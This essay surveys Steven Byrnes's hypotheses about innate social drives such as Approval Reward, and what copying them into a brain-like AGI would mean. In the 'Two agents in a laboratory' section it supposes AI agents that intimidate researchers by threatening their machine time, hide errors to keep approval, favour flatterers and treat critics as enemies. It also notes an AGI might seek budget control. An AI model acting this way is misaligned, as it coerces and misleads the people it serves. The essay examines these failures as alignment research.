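Researchers could build a more decisive test on the feeding experiments with low-ranking monkeys. They could record from neurons in onlooking monkeys while the onlookers viewed the face of a harmless groupmate, then teach that groupmate to open a food box and record again. For comparison, the onlookers would also see a feared dominant animal and a groupmate that had been nearby whenever food appeared but had done nothing to produce it. Cells that began responding only to the skilled animal, and kept responding after the food stopped, would be good candidates for a response to competence.

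The human version would compare responses to an expert who poses no threat, an unskilled person who can impose penalties, and someone who wins only by luck. Homology would become much more likely if the response to the expert came from the same types of cell as in monkeys, with the same active genes, inputs and outputs. To continue the invented example, suppose such a match would occur 60% of the time if the response were inherited from a common ancestor and 5% of the time if it were not. Someone who started with even odds and found a match should put the chance of inheritance at about 92%. Even so, the match might show only that both species use the same cells to learn about useful companions, so researchers would also want to know how early in life the response appears.

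A new element in the human hypothalamus or brainstem would be evidence that prestige is a new adaptation, if it responded to skilled people and affected how others treated them. These regions matter because their basic wiring probably depends less on individual experience than the cortex's does. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes includes them in what he calls the Steering Subsystem, the part of the brain whose workings he thinks genes specify. But an unusual human cell type there would not be enough, since it might help control body temperature, childbirth or something else these regions regulate.

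The comparison will be hard to make in humans. Researchers can identify cell types in tissue from people who have died, but not what made those cells fire, while fMRI measures activity without identifying the cells. The hypothalamus and brainstem are also small, and breathing and head movements blur the images. Noonan and colleagues reduced some of this blurring by scanning anaesthetised monkeys in a frame that held their heads still, with a machine controlling their breathing. Human studies of status rarely report brainstem activity, which may reflect the limits of the scanners as much as any difference between the species.

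## Whether a brain-like AGI's status drives could be copied from conserved circuits

Steven Byrnes is trying to work out how the human brain produces social drives, in case someone builds an AGI that learns and forms desires in a similar way. He argues that if engineers understood how people come to care about one another, they would have a starting point for making such a machine care about people. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint from the Astera Institute that revises a 2024 post, sets out his hypothesis. The preprint is a research proposal. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, and neuroscientists have not yet identified the main circuits he describes.

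### Learning and steering

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts with random settings and learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules that genes specify. These rules include the innate drives, which make pain bad and make food good when a person is hungry. The Asterisk essay *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* endorses this division and compares the Learning Subsystem to an artificial neural network, which can learn almost anything. The Steering Subsystem supplies the goals and rewards that determine what the Learning Subsystem learns.

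In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes separates rewards from desires. A reward is a signal in the brain. Eating cheese produces one in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself isn't a reward. A desire is for something the brain has learned to recognise and that was on the person's mind just before a reward arrived. For example, people aren't born wanting world peace, but they can come to want it if thinking about it is rewarding. The desire fades if the thought stops predicting reward. An engineer who followed this plan would therefore write the rule that issues rewards into an AGI, rather than the goal "seek prestige", and a desire for prestige might or might not develop.

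Byrnes uses hunger as his model of such a rule. One group of neurons in the hypothalamus responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, making food rewarding and reducing growth, fertility and sensitivity to pain. He hopes to describe social drives just as precisely. But in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* he says he doesn't necessarily want AGIs to seek status. He uses the wish to be admired as an example because he is confident it is innate.

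### How genes could reward admiration

Suppose Rita makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks Sam is stupid, and Sam feels hurt. He learned everything he knows about Rita, politics and hints, and his cortex stores it as unlabeled patterns of activity. His genes can't have specified which pattern would come to mean "Rita thinks I'm stupid". Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. Learning alone doesn't solve it, because a learning algorithm needs some signal that shows when it has found the right pattern. When a person learns to recognize spiders, the brainstem can provide that signal by detecting a rough shape and a scuttling movement, but no simple shape or sound reliably indicates that somebody admires you.

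The May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes a solution with four steps:

1. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to signs of another person, such as a face or a voice. They trigger a "social attention reflex", which turns Sam's attention to that person.
2. Predictors in the Learning Subsystem learn which thoughts go with the reflex, and can then trigger it themselves. Sam's reflex can now fire when he merely thinks about Rita.
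3. Other predictors learn which patterns in the cortex go with Sam's own feelings. One of them, for example, links his learned concept of pleasure to the brain's innate signal for pleasure. It learns only while he is attending to how he feels.
4. When the reflex fires, Sam briefly stops attending to his own feelings. If Rita is smiling, her smile activates his concept of pleasure, because he has learned that smiling and pleasure go together. The predictor passes this on to the Steering Subsystem, which registers it as Rita's pleasure because the reflex is active.

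The predictor in the third step works rather like a linear probe, a simple tool that AI researchers use to find where a neural network represents something. It has to stop learning during the fourth step. Otherwise it would gradually unlearn the connection between Rita's smile and pleasure, because her smile doesn't reliably go with pleasure in Sam's own body. If the mechanism works, genes have to encode only a way to register that someone else seems pleased or displeased, not a concept of Rita or of admiration.

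### Approval Reward

Byrnes then proposes a circuit that turns other people's apparent feelings into rewards. In simplified form:

reward = F × A × P

P is how pleased the other person seems, and is negative if they seem displeased. F is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. A is the brief surge of bodily arousal from the encounter, which Byrnes treats as a measure of how much is at stake. If a neighbour and a boss are both friendly (F = 1) and equally pleased (P = 1), but A is 1 for the neighbour and 3 for the boss, the boss's pleasure is three times as rewarding. This is a simplification, since Byrnes thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

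So far this explains why Sam wants his friends to be happy, but not why he wants them to admire him. Byrnes's answer is that the circuit is most active when other people's feelings are likely to be about Sam, so he learns to want them to be pleased with him. The earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* uses the example of eye contact, which triggers a strong reaction at a moment when the other person is probably thinking about Sam. The same is true when someone turns to face him or walks up and says "hey".

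Byrnes divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

| | The other person is thinking about Sam | The other person is not thinking about Sam |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Approval Reward: Sam wants friends to think well of him | Sympathy Reward: Sam wants friends to be happy |
| **Enemy** | Provocation Reward: Sam wants to pick fights with enemies | Schadenfreude Reward: Sam wants enemies to suffer |

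In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes treats prestige-seeking as one effect of Approval Reward, along with seeking credit, avoiding blame and following norms. He had previously proposed a separate drive to feel liked or admired. He also used to think that people wanted approval from those they admired, but now thinks they want it from anyone who makes an encounter feel important. Researchers could test this by comparing how rewarding people find praise from a powerful person who knows little about a skill and praise from an expert who has no power. If the newer view is right, the powerful person's praise could be more rewarding.

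Byrnes offers several reasons to think the wish for admiration is innate. Children want respect from an early age, even when it brings no obvious benefit. He would also be happier to learn that the actor Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help him more. He believes the wish exists in every culture but varies greatly between individuals, as sensitivity to pain does. These observations are also compatible with learning. Approval comes with food and comfort from infancy, so children could learn to value it for itself, and differences in experience could explain why the wish varies.

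Byrnes says his confidence falls as the hypothesis becomes more specific. He is sure about the innate detectors and the predictors, but calls his accounts of particular social drives speculative and oversimplified. He doesn't know where to find the neurons that separate friends from enemies.

### Why he rejects an innate drive to lead

In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes describes leading as having one's own preferences count for more in a joint decision, such as where to eat. He thinks people want to lead because it gets them what they already want, not because they have an innate drive to lead. He suspects that they do have innate drives to feel admired and to feel feared, and being admired or feared makes leading easier. But people sometimes prefer to follow. A tourist in a dangerous country defers to her guide, and a nervous worker may let a colleague decide how to carry an expensive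 machine to avoid being blamed if they drop it.

If Byrnes is right, an engineer couldn't prevent an AGI from seeking control just by leaving out status drives. An AGI that wanted only to cure a disease could still want the final say over a laboratory's budget, because that would help it find a cure.

### What each account of prestige would require

If Chapais is right that human admiration grew out of attraction to high-ranking groupmates, an engineer could copy the part of the primate circuit that produces this attraction. Learning could then connect it to new kinds of skill, much as the word "spider" comes to trigger a reaction first triggered by the sight of one. This account is the most promising for anyone who hopes to copy status drives from monkeys, but the engineer would still have to find out what the circuit responds to. If it responds to useful allies, the AGI might be drawn to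 powerful people whether or not they were good at anything else.

If Henrich and Gil-White are right, an engineer who copied the conserved circuits would also need whatever natural selection added in humans. Byrnes objects to explanations that posit an innate drive to imitate successful people, because it would be as hard for genes to encode a way to recognize success as a way to recognize admiration. He attributes such imitation mainly to a general process in which people come to like things they associate with what they already like, as when a fan who adores a singer wants to go to whichever bar the singer likes. He thinks simple innate reactions, such as a reflex to look at faces, add to this process.

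His objection rules out only some versions of Henrich and Gil-White's theory. Selection could have strengthened a simple reaction that genes can specify, such as interest in a person whom several others are facing. That would help explain why the children in Chudek and colleagues' study copied models whom bystanders had watched. A macaque might have a weaker form of this reaction, or lack it, so an engineer who copied only the macaque's circuit could build an AGI that took little interest in experts.

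If people defer to others in return for benefits, the engineer could leave out a prestige circuit and give the AGI ordinary rewards and a way to learn who provides them. Byrnes describes a similar process in which Alice does Beth a favour, and Beth then likes her a little more and becomes readier to do what Alice wants. He suspects that much of the way humans exchange favours is a by-product of this general process. The leaders in Price and Van Vugt's theory might need something more, such as resentment of people who accept a leader's protection but show no respect.

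On the learned-habit account, the engineer would copy only general learning and a few basic rewards, and the AGI's respect for experts would depend on its training. Heyes's *Rethinking Norm Psychology* challenges the view that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for processing social rules, and proposes a cultural-evolutionary explanation instead. If prestige works the same way, engineers would learn more from studying child development than from studying the hypothalamus.

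### Uniquely human behaviour from older circuits

An old circuit can produce new behaviour if the Learning Subsystem gives it new things to respond to. Byrnes noticed that when someone important to him compliments one of his posts, he immediately wants to reread it. He thinks he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph. Monkeys don't do this, perhaps because they can't write or imagine a reader. The rule that makes another individual's pleasure rewarding could be the same in monkeys and humans.

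Byrnes thinks this rule might exist even in rodents. He cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and freed trapped rats only if they felt friendly towards them. But he accepts that rats might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding, so the experiments show that rats help one another without establishing that they have his proposed circuit.

Some human behaviour may also depend on what a community has already learned. One reader of *Social drives 2* objected that Approval Reward could keep people punishing those who break norms but couldn't start the practice, because nobody would win approval for it until people saw punishment as a sign of good values. Byrnes replied that people first become angry with anyone who gets in their way, such as a sister who insists on sushi when they want pizza. In his account, observers learn from this that anger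 reveals what a person cares about. Someone can then mock a stranger's jeans to show a friend that they share the friend's taste.

If this explanation is right, punishing people for unfashionable clothes requires no human-specific circuit, even if only humans do it. The same drives could then produce different behaviour in AGIs that learned from different communities.

### Admiring and wanting admiration

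Most of the evidence from monkeys is about how individuals treat those with high rank or valuable skills, as is Henrich and Gil-White's theory. An AGI with a copy of the circuits behind this behaviour might watch capable people and try to stay near them, but it wouldn't necessarily want anyone to admire it.

Henrich and Gil-White think the central adaptation behind prestige is for granting it to others. Byrnes thinks people can grant prestige mostly through general learning, but need an innate circuit to want it. Both could be right, in which case an engineer who wanted to reproduce human prestige would need to copy both mechanisms. She might choose not to, because a machine that respected expertise but had no desire for prestige might be more useful than one with the full set of human drives.

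There is very little evidence about whether other animals want admiration. Byrnes mentions Arabian babblers, birds that reportedly compete to do one another favours, such as standing guard or pushing food down each other's throats. He suggests they may have something like a drive to feel admired. Even if they do, birds and humans could easily have evolved it separately.

A more useful experiment would give a skilled monkey two levers that deliver the same amount of food. Its groupmates could see it use one lever but not the other, and would get no food from either. If the monkey preferred the visible lever, it might want an audience. Researchers would need to check that it didn't just want company, perhaps by also letting it choose between eating near its groupmates and eating alone.

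### Two agents in a laboratory

Suppose an AI agent schedules equipment for ten researchers and disagrees with them ten times a week. It can impress them by solving technical problems or intimidate them by threatening to cut their machine time. They give way five times a week if it impresses them and eight times if it intimidates them.

The first agent has only a drive for rank, loosely modelled on a macaque's, and gets a reward of 1 whenever someone gives way. It earns 8 by intimidation and 5 by impressing people, so it chooses intimidation. If half the intimidated researchers could move to another laboratory, intimidation would leave it with only five disagreements a week, of which it would win four, so it would do better to impress people. Its good behaviour would therefore last only as long as people could leave. A real macaque also needs friends and allies, so it might be more restrained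 than this agent.

The result also depends on what counts as giving way. Byrnes sketches a human drive to feel feared. He also calls it a drive to receive submission, because he thinks a single signal in the Steering Subsystem probably leads to both fear and submission. If the agent's reward required signs of fear or submission, impressing people would earn it no reward, even when they did what it wanted.

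The second agent has Approval Reward. Let F and A be 1 for everyone, and let P be 1 for each researcher who seems pleased with the agent and −1 for each who seems displeased. If the agent impresses people, eight seem pleased and two displeased, for a total of 6. If it intimidates them, one seems pleased and nine displeased, for a total of −8. The agent chooses to impress them even though it gets its way less often, and it would make the same choice if they couldn't leave.

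This agent could still behave badly. If it found an error in a popular project, it might keep quiet because reporting the error would lose it approval. Byrnes attributes sycophancy, sugar-coating and feigned ignorance in people to the same motive. The agent might also give more machine time to researchers who flattered it, just as powerful people tend to surround themselves with flunkies. Because its reward depends on how people seem to feel, it could avoid disapproval by ignoring unhappy researchers or persuading itself that they were satisfied.

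The most serious danger is that the agent might come to see its critics as enemies. If F changed to −1 for the nine researchers it had intimidated, their displeasure would be worth 9. The one satisfied researcher would bring the total to 10, more than the 6 it could get by impressing everybody. Byrnes's simplest remedy is to keep F positive for everyone. But he worries that an AGI without spite might fail to recognise spite in others, because in his mechanism an observer reads other people's feelings through its own. He is considering giving AGIs very little spite, or perhaps including it only during training.

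The level of arousal (A) also matters. Byrnes suspects that some sociopaths have unusually low arousal, which would make both approval and other people's happiness less rewarding. In a discussion of *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he suggests that such people may still seek dominance because it depends on a different drive. But his sketch of that drive also includes arousal, so low arousal should weaken it too. An engineer would need to know how the two drives differ before relying on Approval Reward to prevent intimidation. Byrnes doesn't claim that Approval Reward would definitely make an AGI safe.

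### Objections to the division

*Cortical Instinct Theory*, a preprint that isn't a reply to Byrnes, argues that the human neocortex learns and also generates complex and abstract drives. If so, an engineer who copied only the hypothalamus and brainstem could miss some distinctively human drives.

Byrnes accepts that genes give parts of the cortex different roles, so that activity in one area is likely to represent sounds and activity in another sights. But he argues that this isn't specific enough for social drives. Hearing that Xiu thinks you are cute may feel very different from hearing that Fang does, although the brain builds both thoughts from the same kinds of information. This is a good argument against innate reactions to Xiu or Fang, but it doesn't rule out an area of the cortex that genes have prepared to represent what other people think of us.

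The symbol grounding problem could be a reason to reject the division. If genes can't connect rewards to learned concepts, perhaps the brain doesn't learn all its concepts from scratch. Byrnes acknowledges this possibility and answers it with his four-step mechanism. The mechanism shows how the division could work, but not that the brain works this way. Part of his case for it is that he can't think of another way to build most social instincts, though someone else might find one.

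One reader suggested, as a simpler alternative, that people have innate reactions to facial expressions. Such reactions would probably be easier to copy from monkeys, because an engineer could study which expressions triggered them. Byrnes replied that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. But blind people could respond to tone of voice instead, so this doesn't rule out innate reactions to expressions of feeling in general. Byrnes also argued that people would have learned to notice any fleeting expression that affected them many times a day. This argument is stronger against reactions to expressions too brief to notice than against reactions to an ordinary smile.

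The same reader asked why people don't reward themselves all day by imagining that their friends are happy. Byrnes replied that people can't choose what to believe, because their knowledge and senses limit what they can think. Someone sitting at a desk in Boston can't easily think that he is diving off Madagascar. Byrnes declined to explain one part of his answer because he doesn't want to discuss some details of brain algorithms in public, so other researchers can't assess that part.

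Monkeys could still help test the early steps of Byrnes's hypothesis. He suggests finding the brainstem cells that detect faces and tracing their connections to other cells that might produce the social attention reflex. He also thinks that, with enough funding, researchers could map all the connections in a primate or human brain before anyone builds an AGI. They could compare maps of macaque and human brains to look for connections in the hypothalamus that only humans have. They would then need recordings from living brains to find out whether those connections were involved in admiration.
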